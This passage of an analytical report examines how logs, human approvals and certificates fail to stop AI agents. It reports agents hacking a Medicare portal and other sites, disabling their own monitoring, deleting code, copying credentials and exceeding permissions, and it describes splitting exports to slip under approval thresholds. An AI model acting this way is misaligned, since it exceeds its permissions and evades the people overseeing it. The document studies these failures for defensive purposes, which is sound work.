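No automatic check catches every unapproved export, so the home insurance company also logs what its agents do and asks a manager to approve each export. Both controls can work as designed and still fail to stop the customer records from leaving the company. This is an example of what Bromley and Powell call means–ends decoupling.

### From a log entry to a response

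At 2:00 p.m., the support agent emails its spreadsheet of new customers to the marketing firm. The log can help stop this only if the mail system records the email, other software sends the record to the security team's central system, and a detection rule there matches the record and raises an alert. An analyst then has to read the alert, work out that something is wrong, and respond, for example by suspending the agent's account.

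At a well-run company, log collection might take five minutes and the detection rule might run every ten. The analyst might open the alert after half an hour and suspend the account ten minutes later. The full response could take up to 55 minutes, while the email took about two seconds. Hiring enough analysts to read every alert within a minute would not stop the spreadsheet from being sent, because collection alone takes far longer than the email. If any one step takes longer than the agent's action, the action finishes before anyone can respond.

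A slow response can still limit harm that builds up gradually. Here is what a company could prevent by stopping an agent five hours after it starts:

| What the agent does | How long it takes | What a response after five hours prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Emails one spreadsheet | 2 seconds | Nothing |
| Deletes 48,000 files, as in the case TechRadar described | 103 seconds | Nothing |
| Copies a database at a steady rate | 20 hours | 75% of the copying |
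| Emails a new customer list every Monday for a year | 52 weeks | 51 of the 52 emails |

Many companies probably need at least that long. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey for Zenity, which sells security software for agents, 58% of respondents said detection and response take five hours or more. EMA's results on containing agents were similar. The estimates in both surveys may be too low because they can't include incidents that nobody detected.

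In the Zenity survey, 53% of organizations said their agents exceed their intended permissions "occasionally or sometimes". The Alliance calls such violations routine, a stronger term than the respondents' answer. But even occasional violations are a problem when the response takes five hours. Only 15% of organizations said that more than three-quarters of their agents have a defined owner. When an agent without an owner sends an odd email, the analyst who sees it has nobody to ask whether it was legitimate, and the response takes even longer.

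### Attacks that leave a record but raise no alert

The best available measurements of how often a log entry becomes an alert come from ordinary cybersecurity. Picus, which sells attack simulations, ran more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' systems between January and June 2026. Underhill (2026) reports in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* that the customers' defenses prevented 69% of the attacks and logged 58%, but raised a meaningful alert for only 14%. The share logged had risen from 54% a year earlier, while the share that raised an alert had not changed.

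The 14% alert rate looks worse than it is, since a blocked attack may not need an alert. But if the 14% and the 69% block rate describe the same attacks, between 17% and 31% of attacks were neither blocked nor reported, which is still a lot. The figure is 17% (100 − 69 − 14) if every alert was about an attack that got through, and 31% (100 − 69) if every alert was about a blocked attack.

An agent starts with a valid login, so the most relevant results are for simulated attackers who had already logged in. The defenses prevented only 37% of what these attackers did, and only about 10% of quiet activity such as exploring a system and collecting data. An agent compiling a customer list would look much like this quiet activity. However, the simulations imitate hackers, not AI agents, and Picus benefits commercially when its tests reveal gaps.

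Some actions interfere with logging or monitoring itself. The defenses blocked only 1% of simulated attempts to stop a computer from recording typed commands. In October, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

Picus traced 49% of failures in detection rules to performance problems, up from 24% a year earlier, and 41% to problems with collecting logs. A company can fix both and still miss the export, because more alerts mean more work for the people who read them. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that security teams' AI-related alerts rose 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% were noise. A team that received 100 such alerts a day in February would have received 785 a day in June, about 46 of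 them genuine. At five minutes per alert, the daily work would have grown from about 8 hours to 65. A team that can't hire enough analysts has to skip alerts, read them faster or make the detection rules less sensitive. These figures probably come from a single vendor's customers, and other companies may have seen much smaller increases.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a public website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) shows how long each step of the response took, based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

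OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare portal's server without an account or password. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, listed its files, and created a small test file.

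| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaches the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the portal has the vulnerability | 88 |
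| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials learn of the breach | 92 |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

Albanese said the breach happened on July 18, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The tabled documents give the date as June 19, and *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also places it in June.

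OpenAI evidently had a record of what its agent did, because it found the breach by reviewing what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. But nobody examined that record in time to act on it. OpenAI then took about a month to tell Services Australia, which it did by emailing an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, on a Friday afternoon, in what the agency calls a "daily sweep", and started checking the vulnerability on Monday. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on September 22.

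Faster communication would have done little to protect the data, since the breach took about an hour. To prevent it, someone would have had to notice the agent's attempts as they happened, or the portal would have had to withstand them. An Australian inquiry is examining why the country's security agencies did not detect the breach before OpenAI reported it.

The harm was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the data as "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had deleted data or kept any access. If an agent had copied patients' records, the same delays could have meant that those patients didn't find out for three months.

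OpenAI was also slow to notice or disclose other incidents. One of its agents spent days hacking the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (iTnews) cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that a group of OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. In September, OpenAI said it was introducing a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. Other developers may have had similar incidents they have not found or announced.

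### What happens to an approval request

An approval has a great advantage over a log because the action waits for the reviewer. At the insurance company, the export does not start until the manager answers. But the approval prevents harm only if the software asks for it and the manager reads the request, has enough information to see the danger, and refuses.

The manager might see only "Send email with 1 attachment?" and the marketing firm's address. The request doesn't show that the agent has just read hundreds of customers' accounts, or that the company has no data-sharing agreement with the firm. A diligent manager could look this up, but probably won't if 60 more requests are waiting and the last 200 were harmless.

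The most detailed data on approvals come from Anthropic's Claude Code, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cited the 93% figure to argue that human review is not working as a meaningful safety check.

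A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that reviewers aren't paying attention. If one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves the other 99. To find out whether reviewers are paying attention, someone has to show them a request they should refuse.

Anthropic tested human approval with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

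If managers at the insurance company did only as well as these testers, they would let through about 17 of every 20 exports that they should refuse. Managers might do better, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose from a mistake. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was replacing most approval requests with its automated check. Still, Yan's simulation also suggests that people often approve actions they should refuse, because its participants had approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

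Anthropic examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, a grading model found a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was about as serious as deleting rows from a live database, or worse. Ordinary sessions are probably much safer than flagged ones, so this is not an overall failure rate, but it does show that serious harmful actions happen in real projects despite manual approval.

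Many users also avoid approval requests altogether. As of June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that requires approval for every risky command may therefore have employees whose agents run those commands without it.

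These habits change with experience. The Decoder describes an Anthropic study from early 2026 in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent somewhat more often, so some of them may have stopped reading every request and started watching the agent's work as a whole, which could be a better use of their attention. It would not protect the customer records, though, because interrupting the agent after it has sent an email does not bring the email back.

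### Whether training helps

The insurance company could train its managers to read requests more carefully. Nobody seems to have run a large trial of such training for people who supervise AI agents, but there is good evidence on a similar problem, spotting phishing emails. These emails try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and employees have to spot them among many harmless messages.

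*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a randomized trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center. The center sent employees a simulated phishing email about once a month for eight months in 2023. Employees in four groups saw training material whenever they clicked the link, while those in a control group saw only an error page.

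Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Averaged over the ten emails in the trial, about 14% of the control group clicked, so training prevented roughly one click in eight. By the end, 56% of all employees had clicked at least once. The effect was so small partly because few people engaged with the training. More than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees formally completed fewer than 24% of them. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but people who finish such exercises may already be more careful.

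The center also required a security course every year, and on average 83.7% of employees were up to date with it. Ho and colleagues found no significant link between how recently employees had taken the course and how often they clicked. This comparison was not randomized and can't rule out that the course gave everyone some lasting benefit. But a manager who saw only the 83.7% would know that most employees were taking the course, not whether it worked.

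Click rates can mislead too. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked a link in an email about their Outlook password, compared with 30.8% for one about vacation policy. A company that sent the vacation email one year and the password email the next could conclude that its training had nearly solved the problem, even though the same drop could have occurred without any training.

Managers may do better at approving exports than employees do at reading email, because the insurance company could train a handful of managers thoroughly and judging exports would be an explicit part of their job. The trial mainly gives reason to doubt that a short online course for everyone would raise 13.6% to something close to 90%.

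### What logs and approvals are good for

Logs are useful even when they don't prevent an action. If the marketing firm receives the spreadsheet, the insurance company can use the log to see which customers were on it, warn them, and ask the firm to delete the file. OpenAI found the Medicare portal breach in its records and shared the vulnerability, which a more malicious intruder could have used, so the Australian government could close the portal and move the data to more secure systems.

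Organizations can also use records to prevent the next incident. Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehavior, including one that deleted branches of shared code after misreading an instruction and another that copied an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic used such cases to decide what its automated check should block. The insurance company could similarly improve its mail rule after a spreadsheet leak, but only if someone has the time and authority to change it.

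Some harm cannot be undone, as in the gym-booking case that the Australian Signals Directorate cited. The marketing firm may delete the spreadsheet when asked, but the insurance company cannot check that the firm kept no copy. Logs therefore protect a database with reliable backups much better than they protect secrets.

Approvals probably work better when they are rare. Managers would have more time for each request, and Anthropic's testers did better early in a session. But even then the testers caught only about one dangerous command in six, so reviewers also need better information. A request that reads "Send 214 customers' names and addresses to a firm with no data agreement" is much harder to approve by reflex than one that reads "Send email with 1 attachment?" Such facts helped Wu and Gong's automated check and would probably help human reviewers too.

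People also seem to review plans more carefully than individual actions. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. They may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are evidently reading it. The insurance company might get more careful decisions if it asked a manager to approve the whole task of preparing a customer list for an outside firm instead of each database query and email.

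Anthropic argues that automated review is safer for most users, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its promotional article *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the automated check handle all his coding but personally reviews the agent's actions when they affect other teams.

However, a company that reserves approvals for serious actions needs a way to identify them. If the insurance company requires approval only for emails with more than a certain number of customer records, an agent that splits its export into emails below that limit will never trigger a request, and no manager will have a chance to refuse the export.

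## What self-assessments and certificates miss

The bank that sells the home insurance company's policies can't watch the company's mail filter, logs and approvals itself, so it will probably settle for a self-attestation (the company's formal statement that it meets a requirement) or a certificate from an outside assessor. Both kinds of document are much older than AI agents, and in several industries people have compared them with what they describe.

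### How defense contractors score themselves

Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information for the US military must meet the 110 security requirements of a NIST standard, Special Publication 800-171. They assess themselves and post a score in a government database. The military checks compliance through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program. Under eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology*, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for every requirement it doesn't meet.

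| Points lost if unmet | Number of requirements | Most a contractor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 210 |
| 5, or 3 if partly in place | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| No score | 1 | – |

The possible deductions total 313 points, so the lowest score is −203. The unscored requirement is a written security plan, and an assessor can't complete an assessment without one.

Most of the five-point requirements are ones that, if unmet, could let an attacker seriously damage the network or steal data. Least privilege is worth three points, so a contractor could still score 107 while giving every account, including those its AI agents use, far too much access.

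A contractor can correctly score 110 without having every protection in place. A requirement counts as met if it doesn't apply to the contractor, if the security plan describes a lasting exception to it, or if the contractor can show progress in fixing a temporary deficiency.

### The LOGZONE case

LOGZONE, a logistics company in Huntsville, Alabama, gave itself the full 110 points in October 2021, according to the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*. Government auditors completed their own assessment in February 2024 and gave it −170. The company later agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations that it had knowingly billed the Navy while failing to meet the standard, according to the department's June 2026 press release, *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*, which also reports the audit score.

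LOGZONE's score of −170 means it lost 280 of the 313 points. By the weights in the table, it must have failed at least 76 of the 109 scored requirements, even if it failed all the most heavily weighted ones.

The auditors found this without using their most thorough method. A notice in the Federal Register (2020) describes three levels of assessment (Basic, Medium and High), which differ in depth and in how much confidence the score deserves. Contractors carry out Basic assessments themselves. LOGZONE's audit was a Medium assessment. At that level, government staff review documents and question the contractor but don't require a demonstration of the systems. LOGZONE could probably have found most of the gap by reading its own paperwork critically.

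The government alleges that LOGZONE fell short from May 2021 to March 2025, which includes the day it claimed a perfect score. The company's security could also have worsened in the more than two years between the two scores. The settlement resolves allegations only, and no court has found the company liable.

The case also does not establish what LOGZONE's managers believed, because "knowingly" in the False Claims Act, which penalizes false bills to the government, covers reckless disregard of the truth as well as lying. The managers may have greatly overestimated their protection if they wrote down 110 without checking, but not if they lied about the score.

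The Navy gave LOGZONE a second contract in November 2022, when the perfect score had been on file for a year. The audit exposed the gap, but the alleged failures and the invoices covered by the settlement continued until March 2025, 13 months later. This is a single case, and it was bad enough to end in a settlement, so it can't show how far off a typical contractor's score is.

### Rising scores and falling confidence

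CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to defense contractors, commissions a yearly survey of them. According to MeriTalk (2026), the contractors' average self-reported score was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, then rose to +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. Meanwhile, the share who were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026.

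Contractors who expressed confidence in the 2024 survey were saying that their score was accurate, and the average score was below zero. A company confident in a score of −12 thinks its protection is poor, so these contractors weren't necessarily overestimating theirs. By 2026, contractors claimed much more protection but were less sure of it, so overestimation may have grown even as confidence fell.

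The prospect of outside inspection could explain both trends. The second phase of CMMC, due in November 2026, would have made many contractors hire outside assessors. Contractors still expected this when the survey took place in May 2026, according to CyberSheath's *New Report Shows Defense Contractors’ Self-Reported Cybersecurity Scores Are Rising* (2026). A company that prepares for an assessor closes real gaps and raises its score, but it also learns how much evidence the assessor will want and becomes less sure of that score. Other survey answers fit this account. The share of contractors who found the requirements very hard to understand fell from 54% in 2024 to 40% in 2026, and more of them had adopted basic protections. But only 63% had multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that only 44% had vulnerability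 management.

Contractors also had a growing motive to inflate their scores. Since November 2025, some contracts have required a self-assessment score of at least 88 out of 110. Managers who had rounded a score up to keep a contract would have good reason to doubt it. They might also have become more careful about calling it accurate after other contractors paid to settle similar cases. Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause* mentions settlements of $4.6 million by MORSE Corp and $875,000 by Georgia Tech Research Corporation, and notes that a false certification creates liability even without a breach. The LOGZONE settlement came a month after the survey, so it can't have influenced the responses.

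The 2026 survey covered 302 contractors, but only 67% had submitted a score, so the average is based on about 200 companies. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 80 points, and the earlier samples were of similar size, chance would rarely change the average by more than about 16 points from one year to the next. The 45-point jump in 2025 is much too large to be chance, while the 18-point rise in 2026 is borderline. A change in the sample is harder to rule out. If the later surveys reached larger or better-prepared contractors, the average could have risen without any company improving. CyberSheath could test this by comparing only the companies that took part in more than one year.

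Approaching inspection seems the most likely main cause, since it would explain both the rise and the fall. The higher scores may still be wrong. Of the surveyed contractors that had already undergone an outside assessment, 63% passed on the first attempt. The other 37% had presumably expected to pass, or they would have waited. Nearly all the assessed companies had paid a consultant or service provider to help them prepare.

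Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data, found far more confidence two months later. In its *State of CMMC 2.0 Preparedness in the DIB* (2026), 96% of 273 organizations were confident that their score would hold up if someone reviewed it that day. Of these confident organizations, 60% had a current score on file, 36% used a cloud platform authorized by FedRAMP (the US government's security review for cloud services), and 29% had both.

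Kiteworks goes too far in presenting the 29% as the share who can fully back up their confidence. A contractor that keeps all its military data on its own servers doesn't need a FedRAMP platform, and Kiteworks has an interest in recommending one. The missing scores are better evidence of unfounded confidence, since about 38% of the whole sample were confident in a score that they had not submitted or had not kept current. Even among the organizations with the weakest compliance, 80% expected their score to survive a review.

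Kiteworks' 96% and CyberSheath's 65% are hard to compare. CyberSheath counted only contractors who were extremely or very confident, while Kiteworks probably also counted those who were "somewhat confident". In addition, 38% of Kiteworks' respondents were in Europe. Kiteworks also found that 84% were concerned about legal trouble over an inaccurate score, so at least 80% of the sample must have been both confident in their score and worried about it. Most of the respondents who said they were confident can't have been certain.

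### The suspension of outside assessments

On July 13, 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, suspended the second phase of CMMC. The department's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) says the program had created prohibitive costs and was driving innovative companies out of military work. Contractors must still meet the standard and assess themselves, and the government will still carry out selected assessments. The department told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments even from existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026).

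The complaint about cost is partly justified. MeriTalk reports that the Small Business Administration estimated the cost to a small business at $593,800 per certification with an outside assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. But this means that about two-thirds of the cost remains without an outside assessor. The department asked the industry for comments, and Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* describes internal summaries of 997 responses. Many respondents complained about software licenses, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Most of those costs come from the security standard, which the suspension left in place.

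There may also have been too few assessors. By late 2025 the program had 92 approved assessment organizations and 633 certified assessors, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. The department expected more than 118,000 companies to need certificates, which would generally have lasted three years, so each organization would have had to complete more than 400 assessments a year, or more than one a day. Assessors under that pressure would be tempted to hurry. Even The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment organizations, wants to reduce inconsistent interpretations of the standard.

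SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that the department had received more than 1,100 responses by September and that over half of respondents supported the pause. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said the program should rely less on assessments of a single moment. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. Hive Systems says these include clearer guidance for assessors and perhaps a narrower restart of the second phase, but the department had not approved any of them.

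Davies is right that a three-year certificate is little evidence of compliance in the third year. But a self-assessment also describes a single moment, and no independent assessor has to check it. A contractor with a mistaken score of 110 is now less likely to find out. Government auditors could still find the mistake, as they did at LOGZONE. But 57% of the organizations in Kiteworks' survey didn't know that these government assessments were continuing, which must weaken their deterrent effect.

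### Payment-card scans that passed insecure shops

Outside certification can also fail, and payment card security provides a direct test of this. Shops that accept cards must meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. A small online shop typically fills in a questionnaire about its own security and pays an approved company to scan its website every three months. If the scan finds a serious enough flaw, the shop is supposed to fail until it fixes it.

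Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested six payment-card scanning services on BuggyCart, a shop website they built with 35 security flaws that they could switch on and off. All six services certified versions of the site that still had major flaws.

Unlike ordinary customers of a scanning service, the researchers knew which flaws a scan should find, because they had planted them. A real shop that passes a scan sees only the certificate, so it can't tell whether the scanner found nothing because the site is secure or because the scanner is poor.

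The researchers then wrote a lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. It found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. This finding differs from the first because the researchers didn't know which of these sites had passed a commercial scan, and some may have ignored the rules. A violation can also be hard for thieves to exploit, as with an outdated encryption setting. But the scanner probably missed other flaws, because it had to avoid disrupting the sites.

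The causes are partly financial and partly technical. The shop chooses and pays the scanning company, and a company that gives failing results more often than its competitors will lose some customers. A scanner that sees a website only from outside also can't tell how the shop stores passwords, for example, and changing who pays wouldn't fix that.

The standard has since become stricter. Version 4.0 came out in 2022, and its last new requirements became mandatory at the end of March 2025. Shops now need an automated tool that detects and blocks attacks on their public web applications. Many must also list the scripts on their payment pages and watch for tampering, because criminals often steal card numbers by inserting a script. Small online shops that leave card payments to an outside processor now need quarterly scans too.

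In January 2025, however, the council that runs the standard removed the script requirements from the questionnaire for those small shops. To use it, a shop must instead confirm that its site is not susceptible to script attacks. This replaced a specific control with another self-attestation, made by the businesses least able to judge whether it is true. Nobody seems to have repeated the BuggyCart test under the new version, and shops still choose and pay their scanners.

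### An experiment on who pays the auditor

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) isolated the effect of auditors' incentives by changing them and leaving everything else alone. They studied factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which required those with a high potential for pollution to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

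The researchers worked with the regulator and took 473 factories, of which they randomly assigned 233 to a new system for two years. The other 240 kept the old one. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so a factory couldn't shop around for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of a payment from the factory.
- Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories and measured the same emissions again.
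- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors repeatedly reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust that factories release into the air. The engineers' measurements put the share at 59%.

These two numbers show that a clean audit was weak evidence of compliance. Suppose every factory the auditors reported was in fact breaking the limit. Then of every 100 factories, 93 had a clean report, and 52 of those 93, or 56%, were breaking the limit. Without any audit, the regulator's best estimate of the chance that a factory was breaking the limit would have been 59%, so a clean report lowered that estimate by only three percentage points.

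Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a reading falsely as within the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one, where somebody else paid them and might check their work. Because the same people used the same equipment under both systems, this is good evidence that incompetence alone does not explain the false reports under the old one.

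Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The researchers measured pollution separately from the audits, so more honest reporting can't explain the reduction. Evidently the factories had been able to pollute less all along, and did so once a false report was no longer easy to buy. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors for the whole state.

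Since the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed. A bank that chose the auditor itself but made none of the other changes, for example, might not get the full 80%. The regulator could also fine a factory or shut it down, which gave the factories a reason to care about an honest report. An honest report on an AI agent will have less effect if the reader does nothing about a bad result.

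Pollution is also easier to check than security. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. For an AI agent, the closest equivalent to a second measurement is to have someone else attempt the same forbidden action, but the agent may behave differently the second time.

### What certificates for AI cover

The insurance company could get several documents about its AI from outside assessors. The best known are probably ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1, which examine very different things.

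ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organization manages AI. An auditor checks whether the company has an AI policy, has made people responsible for it, assesses risks and effects on people, reviews its own performance and corrects problems. The company can omit some of the controls the standard lists if it justifies doing so. The insurance company could therefore identify unapproved exports as a risk, decide that its standing prompt is an adequate response, document that decision well, and possibly still be certified. A good auditor might object, but the standard does not require anyone to attempt an unapproved export.

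In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria cover security and, if the company wishes, other subjects such as confidentiality and privacy. They apply to any computer system and were not written for AI agents. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three months to a year.

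A Type 2 report is much better evidence than a policy, but its value depends on which controls the company describes. Suppose the insurance company's control is "A manager approves every export of customer records." The auditor asks for a list of the quarter's exports, picks 25, and finds a manager's approval for each. The auditor can honestly report no exceptions. But if the list comes from the approval system, it contains only the exports that somebody requested approval for. The spreadsheet that the support agent emailed without asking isn't on the list, so the auditor can't pick it.

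AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what agents do. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also insures AI agents, launched it in 2025. Assessors review a company's policies and safeguards, and testers try to make the agent misbehave, for example by leaking data or taking actions it shouldn't. Such a test could catch an agent that exports customer records just because a sales manager asks. But it covers only a sample of what people might ask, and only the agent that the company submits.

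| Document | Main evidence | Who pays | Usual repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Management processes, records and interviews | The organization under audit | Full audit every three years, smaller ones yearly |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Samples of how described controls operated | The organization under audit | Usually yearly |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Review of safeguards and attacks on the agent | The organization under audit | Certificate yearly, technical tests at least quarterly |

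How often assessors return matters more for agents than for most older software. The insurance company can switch its support agent to a new model, rewrite its prompt or connect it to another tool in an afternoon. Suppose somebody mistakenly widens the agent's permissions on a random day, and only the next test would reveal it. The mistake would last six months on average with yearly tests and about six and a half weeks with quarterly ones. Even the shorter period leaves enough time for an export, which takes two seconds. The company could run cheap tests of its own after every change, and a certificate that required them would be more useful than one that only required more frequent visits from assessors.

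In all three cases, the organization chooses and pays its assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old system. These assessors may be less lenient than Gujarat's were, because accounting firms review one another's work and can lose their licenses, and accreditation bodies supervise the firms that issue ISO certificates. But this supervision mostly concerns how an assessor worked. It rarely has a second team repeat the tests on the client's systems, which is what made a false report risky in Gujarat.

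AIUC's insurance business gives it a different incentive. If an insurer certifies a dangerous agent and then has to pay for the damage, it loses money, much as Gujarat's auditors lost income when their readings were wrong. The strength of this incentive depends on how much of the risk the insurer keeps and on whether the certified companies buy its insurance. But a company that sells certificates also earns more when more companies pass. No published study yet seems to show whether agents with any of these certificates cause fewer incidents than similar agents without one.

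A careful reader can still learn a lot from these documents. A SOC 2 Type 2 report lists the auditor's tests, the exceptions found, and the systems covered. The bank could check whether the report includes the customer support agent and whether it mentions email or file sharing. If the bank asks only whether the insurance company "has SOC 2", the truthful answer could be yes even if the report covers the claims database but none of the agents that can read it. The report is even less likely to include the claims analyst's unlisted weekend project.

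## How managers come to believe the controls work

The home insurance company's directors rely on summaries almost as much as the bank does. None of them has seen the mail filter, and their information about it has passed through several people, each with reasons to shorten it or make it sound better.

### From the engineer to the board

Suppose the engineer who set up the filter realizes that it checks only attachments. The support agent could paste customer records into a message or upload them to a file-sharing site, and nothing would stop it. The engineer reports this, and the news might travel upward like this:

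| From | To | What the report says | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Security manager | "The filter only checks attachments. The support agent can send records by two other routes, and other agents may be able to as well." | Very little |
| Security manager | Security chief | "Some gaps in outbound controls for AI agents. Fix planned for next quarter." | The two routes, and the fact that an export is possible today |
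| Security chief | Risk committee | "AI data protection: amber, improving. 97% of staff have completed AI training." | Any mention of exports |
| Risk committee | Board | "AI policy in place. No incidents reported." | The gap |

The engineer's warning gets lost on its way to the directors without anyone lying. The security manager has 30 other items to report, so the two routes become "some gaps", and the planned fix makes them sound half solved. The security chief wants a number, and 97% is easy to produce and compare with last year's figure because the company knows how many employees it has and how many finished the course. Nobody knows how many routes the filter misses, so the engineer's warning has no percentage attached and drops out of the report. The directors may then take "no incidents reported" to mean that none occurred.

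This chain is invented, but researchers have found similar distortions in software projects. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) draws on 14 studies of how people report the status of IT projects. In one study, the researchers reviewed the records of 56 experienced project managers, who wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so at least 40% of the reports made a project look better than it was. If three people in a row each did this 40% of the time, independently, only about 22% of reports would reach the top without anyone making the project look better. That share could be higher, because a manager who knows that a colleague is an optimist can correct for it.

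Fear explains part of this. Project managers were more likely to misreport when the executive in charge had more power over their careers, and when they trusted that executive less. One interviewee kept escalating problems until the employer ended their job. Employees were also less likely to report a potential problem if they thought they were responsible for it and still had time to fix it. The insurance company's engineer is in this position, having configured the filter and perhaps hoping to close the gap before anyone exports anything.

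*Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (Smith, Keil and Depledge, 2001) reports an experiment that varied how much harm would follow if a person kept quiet about a failing project, and how much wrongdoing the person had seen. These two factors explained a significant part of people's reluctance to report. An unchecked AI agent often involves no wrongdoing and has done no harm yet, so an engineer who notices it may not feel much obligation to press the issue.

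Managers can also receive bad news and not act on it. In late March 2013, a consulting firm gave a clear warning about HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, and some senior White House officials reportedly heard about it in April. Some lawmakers said that Congress was still being told in September that the project was on track. The website failed at its launch in October. Researchers call this reluctance to hear bad news the "deaf effect". *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* describes a role-playing experiment in which Keil and colleagues found that people were more likely to ignore a warning if the person giving it had no official role in reporting problems, as an auditor or risk manager does. But many auditors also told the researchers that executives had played down or ignored their reports.

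More auditing doesn't always help. In a study of US state government managers who reported to an IT oversight board, some responded to auditors' questions by hiding the true status of their projects. The auditors concluded that the managers were incompetent or deceptive and increased their scrutiny, which led to more hiding.

None of these studies involved AI agents, and one difference probably makes the problem worse for agents. When a software project launches, everyone finds out whether the product works, but an agent that nobody checks can run for years without a visible failure, so nothing reveals that a report was too optimistic. On the other hand, fixing a mail filter costs much less than canceling a project, so the engineer has less to fear from reporting the gap.

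### The executives who rated their security eight out of ten

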